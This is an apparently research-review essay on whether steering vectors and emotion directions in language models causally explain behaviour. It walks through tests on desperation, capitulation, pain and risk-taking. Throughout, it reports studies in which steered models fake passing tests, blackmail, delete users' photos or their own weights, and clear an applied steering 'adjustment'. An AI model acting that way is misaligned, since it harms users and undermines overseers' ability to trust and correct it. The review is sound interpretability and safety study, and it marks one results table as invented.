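
*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a mathematical reason why behaviour alone cannot single out one direction. The argument starts from an approximation. When a push is small, the resulting change in the model's output scores is roughly proportional to the push. A matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how much each output score changes when each number in the activity changes by one unit. Steering with strength s along a direction v then changes the scores by

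s × Jv

Suppose that some other direction n has no effect on the scores, so that Jn = 0. Adding n to the steering direction makes no difference:

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

Any multiple of n works equally well, so infinitely many directions have the same effect as v.

Suppose a model's activity consists of three numbers, and the model has two output scores, one for cheating and one for reporting the problem honestly. The cheating score changes by the sum of the changes in the first and third numbers, and the honesty score by the sum of the changes in the second and third. The matrix J then has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

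| Push | Change in cheating score | Change in honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, −2, 2) | 2 | 0 |

The push (1, 1, −1) has no effect. Adding it to (2, 0, 0) gives (3, 1, −1), and subtracting it twice from (2, 0, 0) gives (0, −2, 2). All three of these pushes have the same effect, even though (2, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 2) are at right angles. If one researcher derived (2, 0, 0) from stories about desperation and another derived (0, −2, 2) from stories about deadlines, their steering experiments would give identical results.

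However, the directions would give different readings. Activity of (3, 1, 1) gives a reading of 3 on the first direction and 0 on the last, so successful steering is no evidence that a direction can be used for measurement.

In this example, steering does show which part of each push produces the effect. Removing the component along (1, 1, −1) from either push leaves the same remainder, (4/3, −2/3, 2/3), and this remainder produces the whole effect. The experiment cannot show whether the rest of the direction matters, though that part may be what makes the direction resemble desperation.

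The theorem assumes that the model's calculations are smooth enough for the approximation, that prompts vary enough to reveal different levels of the trait, and that steering can affect the output in some way. It also assumes that at least one direction has no effect. Real models may not have such a direction, because they have tens of thousands of output scores and only a few thousand numbers per token, so every direction could affect some score. According to the paper, many directions have very little effect in practice, which makes the equivalence approximate. The proof also treats n as having no effect for every prompt, although J changes from prompt to prompt.

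The paper's estimate of how many such directions exist is weak. The researchers recorded activity on 200 prompts, found that it varied noticeably along about 60 directions in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen 2.5 3B, and counted all the others as having no effect on the output. But pushing activity along a direction where it rarely varies could still have a large effect. Also, 200 prompts with one recording each can reveal at most 200 directions, even if the model uses more.

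In the experiments, the researchers built steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, added random directions at right angles to them, and used classifiers to score the resulting text for each trait. Averaged over the traits, adding the random directions changed the scores by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 threshold under which the researchers treat a difference as negligible. In a larger test with 50 random directions, the average differences for sentiment, the trait closest to emotion, were 0.27 and 0.29, above that threshold.

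However, the added directions did affect the output. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a random direction of the same length moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the random direction moved them further than the steering had. The paper emphasises that these shifts were smaller than the difference between the steering vector and an unrelated random vector, with a ratio of about 0.7 in Qwen. That ratio follows from geometry alone, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times as far apart as either is long, and 1/√2 is about 0.71.

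These experiments therefore show that a coarse measure, such as a formality score, can miss large differences between two pushes, not that the extra component has no effect on the output. A cheating rate is even coarser, since each programming session is counted only as a yes or a no.

This does not show that the "desperate" direction is mislabelled. Sofroniew and colleagues computed it from stories rather than choosing it for its effect on cheating, and the evidence for its label comes from their checks of its readings on other text. The later steering result adds little to that evidence unless steering with other directions would have failed to produce the same effect.

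### A test against a rival direction

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose a competing-target test to check whether steering with another direction would have the same effect. Researchers use the same method to build a second vector for a rival concept, then compare the two vectors' effects on the same outcomes.

Their rivals are two theories of ethics. Kantian deontology asks whether an act follows the right rule, while act utilitarianism asks how much good it does for everyone affected. The researchers gave three open models moral dilemmas, with either a neutral instruction to decide and explain or an instruction to apply one of the frameworks. The difference in the model's activity became the vector for that framework. They then steered the models on dilemmas that they had not used to build the vectors, and another model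 scored every answer from 0 to 1 on how well it applied each framework. For each framework,

specificity = its score when steering with its own vector − its score when steering with the rival's vector

Xu and Sun average this difference over the two frameworks. They set 1/12 of the scale as the smallest useful difference and test whether the true value could plausibly be that large. An upper limit below 1/12 rules out a useful difference, while simply failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

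Instructions separated the frameworks, raising one score and lowering the other, for a total gap of between 0.75 and 1. The vectors did not separate them, as the gap was below 1/12 in every model for all six combinations of method and strength. At the higher strength, between a twentieth and a third of the matched pairs of vectors produced the same answer word for word.

The reason is that the two vectors are mostly the same. Each is their average plus or minus half their difference. If the Kantian vector is (4, 1) and the utilitarian one is (4, −1), the shared part is (4, 0) and the distinguishing parts are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The distinguishing part accounts for 1/17 of each vector's squared length, or about 6%. In the three models, it accounted for 5% to 8%. The shared part resembled the effect of asking the model to apply an ethical framework without naming one, so both vectors mostly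 steered the model towards ethical theory in general.

The main test used weak steering, at most a sixth to a half of the shift that the instructions produced. In Qwen, most of the identical answers were the same as the unsteered answer, so neither vector had changed them. Follow-up tests used the full shift and twice the full shift, but the framework pairs still recovered at most about a sixth of the separation that instructions achieved. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did pass the test in all three models at twice the full shift, recovering between a quarter and four tenths of the separation. The tone vectors have much less in common with each other than the framework vectors do, so steering can be specific when the vectors being compared are different enough.

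Desperation and calm are opposites, like optimism and pessimism in the tone result, so it is easier to get opposite effects from them than to get different effects from desperation and its close neighbours.

### Desperation against urgency

Emotion directions have one advantage over the ethical vectors, because the extraction method removes whatever all 171 emotions have in common. But it doesn't remove what desperation shares with only a few other concepts. Urgency is a plausible rival explanation because desperate people are often short of time, and the "desperate" direction makes the word "urgent" more likely.

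Researchers would first need stories that separate urgency from desperation. In the urgency stories, characters would be in a hurry but have good options, like a confident chef during the dinner rush. In the desperation stories, characters would have run out of options but face no deadline. The same model would write both sets on the same topics, and the researchers would steer with each direction at the same strength, on the same layers and tokens.

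Researchers would also need to score two behaviours in every run. The task could be to write a program that can't pass its tests honestly, with some optional checks that take time. Steering with the desperation vector should mainly make the model fake a pass, while the urgency vector should mainly make it skip the checks and hand in unfinished work with an honest note. Researchers would use written prompts to check the task itself. Telling the model that this is its last chance, with no deadline, should produce a different pattern from telling it that time is short but failure is fine. If the prompts don't separate the two behaviours, the steering vectors' failure to do so would be only weak evidence that the vectors don't distinguish desperation from urgency.

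Suppose the results were as follows. These numbers are invented.

| Condition | Fakes a pass | Skips optional checks |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30% | 20% |
| "Desperate" added | 70% | 55% |
| "Urgent" added | 64% | 61% |

Compared with no steering, the "desperate" direction raises faking by 40 percentage points and the "urgent" direction raises it by 34. Specificity is 70 − 64 = 6 points for desperation and 61 − 55 = 6 points for urgency, so the average is 6. If the researchers had decided that anything below 10 points was too small to matter, and the upper limit of their estimate was below 10, they should stop attributing the faking to desperation in particular. The desperation account would be much stronger if adding "urgent" had left faking at 35%.

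Some existing results compare desperation with other emotions. Adding "sad" reduced blackmail and subtracting "nervous" increased it, so these two unpleasant emotions are not interchangeable with desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues also steered with each of twelve directions while the model completed the sentence "He feels", and measured the probability of all twelve emotion words. Each direction raised the probability of its own word and generally lowered the others. The effects were less specific when the model described itself by completing "I feel", since adding "desperate" also made "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous" more likely. The sentence-completion tests used much stronger steering than the blackmail tests, and they measured which emotion the model names rather than what it does under pressure.

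### Removing a direction

If a model relies on a direction to produce some behaviour in normal use, removing the direction should make that behaviour less common. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested this with capitulation, which is when a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects.

Researchers asked models factual questions and followed each answer with an objection, such as "Are you certain about that?" They built each direction from questions where the model gave way to some objections but not others, taking its average activity before it gave way and subtracting its average activity before it held firm. They then tested the direction on other questions by measuring how often a reversal scored higher than a held answer, where chance is 50%. They had decided in advance that a usable direction should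 reach 70% and beat directions built with shuffled labels.

In three of the models, they removed the direction at every layer and counted reversals on a separate set of questions.

| Model | Accuracy of the direction | Reversals before removal | Change after removal, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 63.2% | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
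| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.8% | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

All three directions beat the shuffled ones by a statistically significant margin, but only removing the strongest had a detectable effect, which was to cut reversals by about a quarter. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's accuracy, not its statistical significance, predicts whether the model uses it.

That conclusion rests on a comparison of three models that also differ in size and training. The smallest model's interval includes a drop of 4.8 points, so its direction may matter as much as the strongest one did. The Llama result is firmer because its interval excludes a drop that large. But 13% of Llama's replies in this experiment degenerated into repetition, whether or not the direction was removed, so the model was not behaving normally.

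The researchers treat the smallest model as a check that removing a direction doesn't change behaviour by itself. A better check would be to remove other directions from the 7B model, ideally ones along which its activity varies just as much. They did not do this, nor did they add the original direction to see whether reversals increased. The 7B result is good evidence that the direction plays some part in capitulation, but about three quarters of the reversals still happened after they removed it.

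None of the steering results for Claude quite match this experiment. Subtracting "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 eliminated both blackmail and cheating in two scenarios, but subtraction lowers the reading by a fixed amount, whatever its starting value, possibly to far below its usual level. That could stop the behaviour even if the direction doesn't normally cause it. To test whether it does, researchers would have to prevent the reading from rising above its ordinary level and see whether cheating still became less common.

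### Readings that change without the behaviour

Another approach is to change the text the model reads instead of changing its activity directly. If a message changes behaviour by changing the model's emotion representations, a second message that changes them in the same way should have a similar effect on behaviour. Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, compared such messages in Qwen3.5-4B.

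The researchers gave the model 50 tasks that required a command-line tool, which always returned an error. A message appeared in the conversation after the model had failed at least five times and its uncertainty about its next token had risen. The most effective message acknowledged the difficulty, told the model it wasn't to blame, and said it could stop or try something else. Other versions expressed the same content impersonally, scrambled the words, or gave technical advice instead. The researchers also trained eight classifiers on stories to produce emotion readings, which they averaged over the ten steps after the message.

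| Message | Gave up | "Desperate" | "Resigned" | "Calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Technical, impersonal | 8% | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Technical, first person | 12% | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Supportive, scrambled | 8% | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Supportive, impersonal | 14% | 0.17 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| Supportive, first person | 36% | −0.08 | 1.20 | 0.58 |

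Giving up was the sensible response, since the tool could not work. The first-person supportive message made the model give up much more often. According to Santana and Vico, the impersonal version moved seven of the eight emotion readings in much the same way. Both supportive messages also made the model more certain of its next tokens. But with the impersonal version, the model gave up in only 14% of runs, not significantly more than the 8% with the technical message.

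The result is evidence against the claim that resignation or calm, as these classifiers measure them, is enough to make the model stop. It is weaker evidence against an explanation based on desperation. Compared with the impersonal technical message, the effective message lowered the "desperate" reading by 0.48, while the impersonal supportive message lowered it by only 0.23. A supporter could argue that desperation has to fall further before the model stops. The count of seven out of eight does not reflect this difference, even though desperation is the emotion that matters most to the dispute.

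The messages also differ in how plainly they give permission. "You can stop if you want" is more direct than "The option to stop is available", and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain the difference in behaviour without any role for emotion. They did not steer the model. Using steering to add the drop in desperation to runs with the impersonal message, where it was missing, would show whether the drop makes the model give up more often.

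### Doses and disruption

Steering that pushes a model outside its normal range may show how the model behaves when something is wrong with it. The preference tests on Claude are the clearest case. Across the 64 activities, the average "blissful" reading ranged from −0.019 for planning a mass-casualty attack to 0.038 for brainstorming creative ideas. Sofroniew and colleagues steered at a strength of 0.5. If the readings are cosine similarities, as their size suggests, this would raise a reading near zero to about 0.45, an increase roughly eight times the gap between the least and most blissful activities.

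The doses in the blackmail and cheating tests are easier to defend. On a set of questions about the assistant's own situation and other topics, the average "desperate" reading was −0.013, and the highest average for any emotion was 0.050, for "empathetic". A steering strength of 0.05 would raise "desperate" to about 0.037, which is high but within the range of those averages. A strength of 0.1 would raise it to about 0.087, well above that range. Readings at single tokens can be much higher than averages, so even a reading of 0.087 might occur naturally at a tense moment. Checking this would require "desperate" readings from the same points in unsteered runs of the same tasks.

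Steering can disrupt a model while leaving its output coherent, and this disruption can make a behaviour more or less common. It could make blackmail rarer by interfering with planning, as strong steering with "angry" seems to have done. It could also make cheating more common if it disrupts what a model has learned in training about stopping to report an impossible test, even if no representation of desperation is involved.

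To rule out the possibility that any push of the same size would have the same effect, researchers usually run a random-direction control. They repeat the experiment with several random directions, keeping the length, layers and tokens the same, and measure how much the behaviour changes. In Sun and colleagues' work on refusals, random directions barely changed the refusal rate, while the arousal direction changed it drastically.

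Random directions don't always have so little effect. Xu and Sun found that a random direction as long as their framework vectors separated utilitarian and Kantian scores about a tenth as much as instructions did. The direction that distinguished the two frameworks had the same effect. Pushes of that size lowered utilitarian scores more than Kantian ones. Without the random control, the researchers could have mistaken this separation for a small but real effect of the framework.

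The appendix detailing Sofroniew and colleagues' steering experiments contains no random-direction control. The nearest substitute is the emotion deflection directions, which had little or no effect on blackmail, so not every direction built from emotional text changes the rate much. But there were only a few of them, and each represents something specific, so they can't be used to estimate how much the blackmail rate varies when steering in random directions.

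Random directions are also an imperfect control because the model's activity varies little along most of them, so the model may respond less to them than to a direction computed from real text. A stricter control would shuffle the emotion labels on the stories, compute directions from the shuffled groups and scale them to the same length as the emotion direction. These directions would reflect natural differences between stories without representing any one emotion. Neither control can distinguish the effect of desperation from that of urgency, so a competing target is also needed.

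### What disruption has trouble explaining

Supporters of emotion directions can reply that disruption alone would not produce results as orderly as those in Claude. Blackmail became far more common when the researchers added "desperate" and disappeared when they subtracted it. Both interventions move the model equally far from its normal state, so if only distance mattered, the rate should have moved in the same direction both times. Adding the opposite emotion, "calm", had the same effect as subtracting "desperate". Cheating changed gradually with steering strength, and most of the seven programming tasks showed the same pattern, so the result does not depend on one odd task or a sudden breakdown at high strength.

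Opposite and graded effects are good evidence against the claim that disruption explains everything, but weaker evidence that the direction represents emotion. Under the approximation behind the non-identifiability theorem, reversing any small push reverses its effect, and doubling the push doubles the effect. We would therefore expect opposite and graded effects from any direction that matters to the behaviour, including one for urgency or for having few options left.

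The emotion account correctly predicted that adding the "desperate" direction would increase blackmail and adding "calm" would reduce it. A random direction that affects blackmail has an even chance of increasing it when added, so one correct prediction could be luck. Two are less likely to be, but these two results are not independent. When the researchers fed the "calm" direction into the output step, "desperate" was among the words it made least likely, so adding "calm" partly amounts to subtracting "desperate".

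In the preference tests, the effects of steering with 35 directions closely matched the predictions from their readings. Luck and disruption can't easily explain that match, but a pleasantness component shared by the directions could. Steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers, even though readings of "blissful" and "hostile" correlated with preferences about equally well throughout the model. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention heads in the middle layers use the emotion representation when the model compares its options. If so, a correlation at one layer is a poor guide to where the model uses the representation.

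The supporters' case is strongest for the claim that the directions influence behaviour. The results for "sad" and "nervous" also give some support to the claim that the "desperate" direction has emotional content. The most informative comparisons would be with emotions closer to desperation. "Trapped", "stuck" and "panicked" are already among the 171 words, so researchers could run the blackmail and programming tests with those directions without writing new stories.

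## Do self-reports and choices agree with the readings?

Emotion readings and steering experiments use the same direction, so if it is mislabelled, both will mislead in the same way and their agreement won't reveal the mistake. Agreement with a measure that doesn't use the direction would be better evidence, because such a measure is unlikely to share the fault. The obvious candidates are the model's self-reports and choices.

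Self-reports are not fully independent of the readings, because the conversation can affect both. A gloomy conversation, for example, could raise both the "sad" reading and the model's answer to "How sad are you?" Training can also determine the answer, since many models have learned to reply that an AI has no feelings. Asking the question may also change the state, as it sometimes does in people. Self-reports are easy to collect, however, and Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 includes the model's own ratings of its sentiment from automated interviews.

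### Ratings before and after the question

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with readings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. To build the wellbeing direction, for example, they had the model answer neutral questions under instructions to be happy or sad, and compared its average activity under the two instructions. After every turn, they asked the model to rate, from 0 to 9, states such as how happy it was "right now", then deleted the question and answer so that they couldn't affect later turns.

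Over the ten turns, the average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the readings fell. Both rose for impulsivity. Within a given turn, how closely the ratings followed the readings depended on where the researchers took the reading. The table shows the change in rating, in standard deviations, associated with a rise of one standard deviation in the reading, with ranges across the four states.

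| Where the reading comes from | Association with the rating |
|---|---|
| The model's response before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| The start of its answer to the question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| The start of its next reply when nobody asks for a rating | −0.02 to 0.04 |

The stronger association after the question is not very impressive, because by then the model is about to output the rating. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the activity at that token may already represent the number.

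The rating question also shifted the readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next turn. A question about the length of the previous response shifted them just as much. The shift varied between conversations, so it did not cancel out when researchers compared them. Readings at the start of two consecutive replies normally correlated at 0.50, but readings after the rating question correlated at only 0.12 with readings after the user's real next message. A conversation with an unusually high wellbeing reading would often no longer stand out after the rating question.

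The ratings depend to some extent on the directions, since steering along a direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The researchers ran random-direction controls only in the two smallest Llama models, where four of the eight effects were larger than those of all 20 random directions.

The ratings were not specific to the state being rated, though. A rating was most closely associated with the direction for its own state in only nine of the 32 combinations, and picking one of the four directions at random would give about eight. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest direction and 0.10 with the wellbeing direction. A finer comparison found that ratings favoured their own direction slightly more than chance. The models' ratings of themselves were associated almost as closely with their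 ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) as with their ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44), so the self-ratings may largely reflect the mood of the conversation.

Larger models did no better at matching ratings to the right direction, although Martorell and Bianchi tested none above 27 billion parameters. Ratings like these are weak evidence for or against an emotion reading.

### A direction for pain

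In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) rely on choices instead. Their definition of pain includes grief, humiliation, acting against one's values and repeated failure as well as physical pain. For each of 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, they computed the average activity on 100 sentences about pain and subtracted the average on 100 control sentences. The controls covered fear, other unpleasant emotions, bad events, painless bodily sensations and neutral facts. They later added test sets for sadness, for intense positive experiences (to check for arousal) and for injuries that don't hurt.

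A random pain sentence had a higher reading on the direction than a random control sentence 93% to 100% of the time. The direction also separated pain from intense positive experiences in every model, so it does not simply track arousal. Sentences about painless injuries had much lower readings than those about painful ones, though still higher than the other controls.

Pain looks more or less distinct from other unpleasant emotions depending on what the researchers subtract. The pain direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with other unpleasant emotions, but the subtraction had already removed much of what they share. When the researchers compared every emotion with neutral text instead, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. Barenholtz found the same pattern with static word embeddings, which also ranked pain sentences above controls 85% to 88% of the time. The embeddings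 were much worse at distinguishing pain from intense positive experiences (66% to 71%), so the models represent something that simple word averages don't capture.

Tagliabue and colleagues also tested whose pain the direction registers, the model's or the user's. Its readings were 0.43 standard deviations above average when a user insulted, threatened or otherwise mistreated the model, and 0.60 below average when users described their own suffering. Readings for fear and other unpleasant emotions were higher when users described their suffering. Static embeddings did not reproduce the gap in pain readings. But the two sets of conversations also differed in content, since the users who suffered were mostly ill, grieving or in crisis. When the researchers changed insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", the readings rose only about half as far above those for neutral conversations.

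*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) used identical insults and changed only whether they were aimed at the assistant, a coworker or the user. In Qwen2.5 32B, insults to the assistant produced the highest readings in 15 of 64 layers, mostly early ones. In the late layers, insults to the coworker and the user produced higher readings. The direction therefore responds to mistreatment of the model, but it responds more to this than to mistreatment of people only in some layers.

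### Buttons that promise relief

Animals in pain often choose food or drink that contains a painkiller. Tagliabue and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in three Qwen 2.5 models. They first fine-tuned the models to stop answering that an AI feels no pain, then steered them along the pain direction and had them press one of two buttons. One button was described as relieving the model's pain, in some cases while also causing harm, such as deleting photos of the user's children. The other was usually connected to nothing. In some trials, pressing the relief button switched off the steering, while in others it had no effect.

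In the trials where relief harmed someone, the two larger models pressed the same button again 24% to 72% of the time if the first press had switched off the steering, and 88% to 97% of the time if it had not. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was almost as large when the researchers steered along a random direction (52 percentage points) as when they steered along the pain direction (58). A simpler explanation than pain relief is that these models hardly ever press harmful buttons without steering, so switching off any steering that makes them do so restores their usual choice.

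Two other results count against relief as the motive. When relief had no downside, the 32-billion-parameter model pressed the button less often under pain steering (56%) than under random steering (81%) or none (86%). It also chose a button 75% of the time when the button only deleted the photos, but 55% of the time when relief was promised as well. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the choices do not track relief.

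What the pain direction did do was make the model choose destructive options. The table shows how often the same model chose them.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
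| Delete the user's photos or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

The difference between pain and sadness is clearest in the lamp comparison. On each of four such comparisons, at most five of 100 further random directions matched the pain direction. The effect is therefore fairly specific to this direction, but it may not be a preference for harm. When asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts. At half the steering strength, most choices stayed near normal. At one and a half times the strength, choices depended on which button was described first.

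When users insulted or dismissed the model, which tends to raise the pain reading, it never chose the button that deletes the family's photos in 560 trials without steering. Deleting the photos is an extreme option, so the reading might still be linked to milder misbehaviour. But these results suggest that a high reading in ordinary use may not have the same effect as steering.

Berg and Kaiser did find something like escape, using a direction for valence instead of pain. They steered the open model OLMo-2 32B, told it only that someone had applied an "adjustment", and gave it a tool to clear the adjustment. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong unpleasant steering and 21% at half the strength, compared with 4% to 5% under pleasant steering and about 7% under random directions. In one turn, it made the choice the direction's name would predict by using the tool, but it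 didn't mention any effect of the steering and wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences.

When steered with the pain direction, the model used the same tool to clear the adjustment on only 2% to 5% of turns, compared with 7% to 9% for random directions. The direction for general unpleasantness therefore behaved more like something to escape than the pain direction did. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that their pain direction may represent a kind of pain that makes animals give up when they can't escape it. This fits with steered models writing about worthlessness and failure. But if pain can explain both seeking relief and not seeking it, relief-seeking can't test whether the direction represents pain.

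### Asking models about injected pain

Ferrara tested whether models can report being steered along the same kind of direction. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, and versions of the two Qwen models with Tagliabue and colleagues' fine-tuning. Each model did a neutral task while steered along the direction for pain, sadness or fear, or along a random direction. Ferrara then asked the model whether anything had changed and offered a choice of pain, sadness, fear, an unemotional push or nothing.

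Steering changes what a model writes, so the model could infer the right answer from its own text. Ferrara therefore ran every trial twice with the same transcript. In one run, the model's stored activity from the task still contained the injected direction, and in the other, the model had only the transcript. If the model can report the state directly, it should name pain more often in the first run.

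In 106 of Ferrara's 108 comparisons for pain, sadness and fear in the smaller models, the injected state produced no correct reports beyond those that the words alone produced. Qwen2.5 32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials with pain steering. Ferrara also tried leaving the steering on while the model answered. At about the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues used, models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself, but the steering had affected its judgements in general, since it also found pain in 38.3% of cases when it judged a neutral passage by somebody else.

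With 98% to 100% accuracy, a classifier could identify from the models' activity just before the report whether Ferrara had injected pain or sadness, so the information was available inside the models. After a little extra training, the models also named the injected state correctly on every new task, but only for the directions covered in training. A Qwen model trained on pain, fear, joy and three other directions called sadness "pain" every time. The success of training therefore doesn't show that untrained models have an unused general ability to report their states.

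Ferrara extended the test to joy, anger and calm, and to the topics ocean, bread and music. Qwen described itself as calm in 85% of trials after steering along the calm direction, up from 41% without steering. The rate was the same when the model had only the words, so the increase is not evidence of a successful self-report. Some states had a small effect beyond that of the words. In Qwen, injecting joy, calm, ocean or music often raised the probability of the matching answer more than that of any other answer, and injecting anger did so at one strength. The effect rarely changed the model's answer, and it never appeared for pain or sadness, or in Llama.

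### Do the two pain studies conflict?

Tagliabue and colleagues measured choices, while Ferrara mostly measured reports, and a direction can affect one without the other. Where the two studies overlap, their results largely agree. Ferrara repeated the choice between deleting photos and turning on a lamp, and Qwen2.5 32B deleted the photos in 80% to 83% of trials under pain steering and 16% to 29% under sadness steering. The results differ more on whether the direction responds most to mistreatment of the model itself, which the studies tested with different sentences and layers.

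Neither study independently supports the name "pain" for the direction. The models' choices changed, but not in the way pain would usually change them. The absence of reports of pain is weak evidence against the name, because the models also mostly failed to report sadness and fear, even when other tests could detect them. It is much stronger evidence that a model can report that nothing has changed while a direction that alters its choices is active.

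### Risk-taking: what models report and what they do

The pain studies steer with directions built from descriptions. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether the source of a direction determines what it can change. They built directions for risk-taking in nine ways, which fall into four groups:

- **Task instructions (two methods).** One uses commands such as to turn over as many cards as possible, and the other uses statements of an intention to play for gains.
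- **The model's own choices (two methods).** Both compare the model's activity in situations where it takes more risk with its activity where it takes less. One uses a difference of means and the other a trained classifier.
- **Descriptions of risk-takers (three methods).** These describe someone who takes risks in areas such as investing, someone who seeks thrills, or a bold character whom the model then plays.
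- **Personality profiles (two methods).** One describes a person whose general traits, such as being outgoing and curious, tend to go with risk-taking. The other assembles the same profile from separate directions for five traits.

The researchers tested each direction in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. They used two tasks and two questionnaires. In one task the model decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other it decides how far to pump up a balloon. In both tasks, going further can earn more but risks a loss. One questionnaire covers general personality and the other covers willingness to take risks.

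They measured each effect by subtracting the result of steering against a direction from the result of steering along it. They expressed the difference in standard deviations of the same measure for random directions, and counted only effects above 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the direction | Effects on behaviour that counted | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
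| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions built from descriptions of people changed how the models answered questionnaires but not how they played, while directions built from the models' own choices did the reverse. Stronger steering did not change this pattern.

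The researchers built the own-choice directions from the same kind of decision that they then measured, which makes the large effect of these directions less surprising. On the other task, the directions kept only 7% of their effect. They seem to capture how a model plays one game rather than a general tendency to take risks.

Task instructions appeared to affect both behaviour and self-report, but possibly through shortcuts. For example, an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible concerns large numbers as well as risk. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such shortcuts, covering quantities, the wording of the task, the format of the answer and a tendency to agree with questionnaire items. They then removed these from the steering directions with the same kind of projection used to clean emotion directions.

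After the researchers removed twelve directions meant to capture shortcuts, the task-instruction directions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18% to 47%). Most of the loss came from removing quantities, and the remaining effect was too small to count at any strength tested. The own-choice directions kept 74%. The 32% figure could be too high, because the twelve directions may have missed some shortcuts. It could also be too low, because taking a risk in this game means choosing more cards, so the removal may have taken out part of what the researchers wanted to keep.

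The directions that changed behaviour had little in common with those that changed self-reports. Removing everything that one set shared with the other left 92% to 102% of the original effects. The researchers could therefore combine one direction from each set and control behaviour and self-reports almost separately. When both directions pushed towards more risk or both towards less, behaviour and self-reports changed in the same way in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed one direction, they changed in opposite ways in 77% of cases, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking greater risks.

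### What this suggests for emotion directions

Adding the "desperate" direction to Claude changed how often it cheated and blackmailed. This contradicts the simplest form of the idea that emotions work like risk-taking, which predicts that adding "desperate" would make a model describe itself as more desperate without changing what it does. That idea is an inference from a different trait, made because emotion directions built from stories also come from descriptions of people.

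The difference may lie in how the researchers measured behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues took the probabilities of a single answer, so the steered model could not reason first. Claude wrote reasoning or code before it acted, and its frantic reasoning in the blackmail test may have helped to produce the threat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also more capable than the four models in the risk study. A less likely explanation is that stories work better because they show people acting, since some descriptions of risk-takers also included actions, such as putting a large share of one's income into a speculative stock.

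The more cautious inference is that success in changing one kind of output doesn't carry over to another. Suppose that adding a "desperate" direction to a small open model makes it complete "I feel" with "hopeless" more often. Given the evidence from risk-taking, we could infer little from that about whether the same direction makes the model cheat. Even if it does, the cause could be something simpler than desperation, such as urgency, just as a tendency to choose large numbers encouraged risky play.

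## How to design a study that supports a causal claim

Suppose researchers want to know whether time pressure makes a model cheat on tests through its representation of desperation. To answer yes, they need separate evidence for each of four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The reading detects desperation | High readings on new text about desperation, and low readings on text that shares only its topic, vocabulary or urgency |
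| The reading predicts cheating | Readings taken before the model cheats distinguish cheating runs from honest ones on new tasks |
| Changing the reading changes cheating | A realistic push along the direction changes the cheating rate more than matched random pushes do |
| The reading carries part of the effect of time pressure | Holding the reading at its calm level removes part of the increase that a deadline causes |

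The order of the tests matters because the later ones are hard to interpret without the earlier ones. For example, if holding down the desperation reading leaves cheating unchanged, desperation may play no part in the cheating, or the direction may never have represented desperation.

### A task on which a deadline can matter

Researchers should first check that a deadline increases cheating at all. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) used prompts to put five models under three levels of stress, up to a threat of replacement, in games they could win by cheating. The prompts had less effect than the researchers expected.

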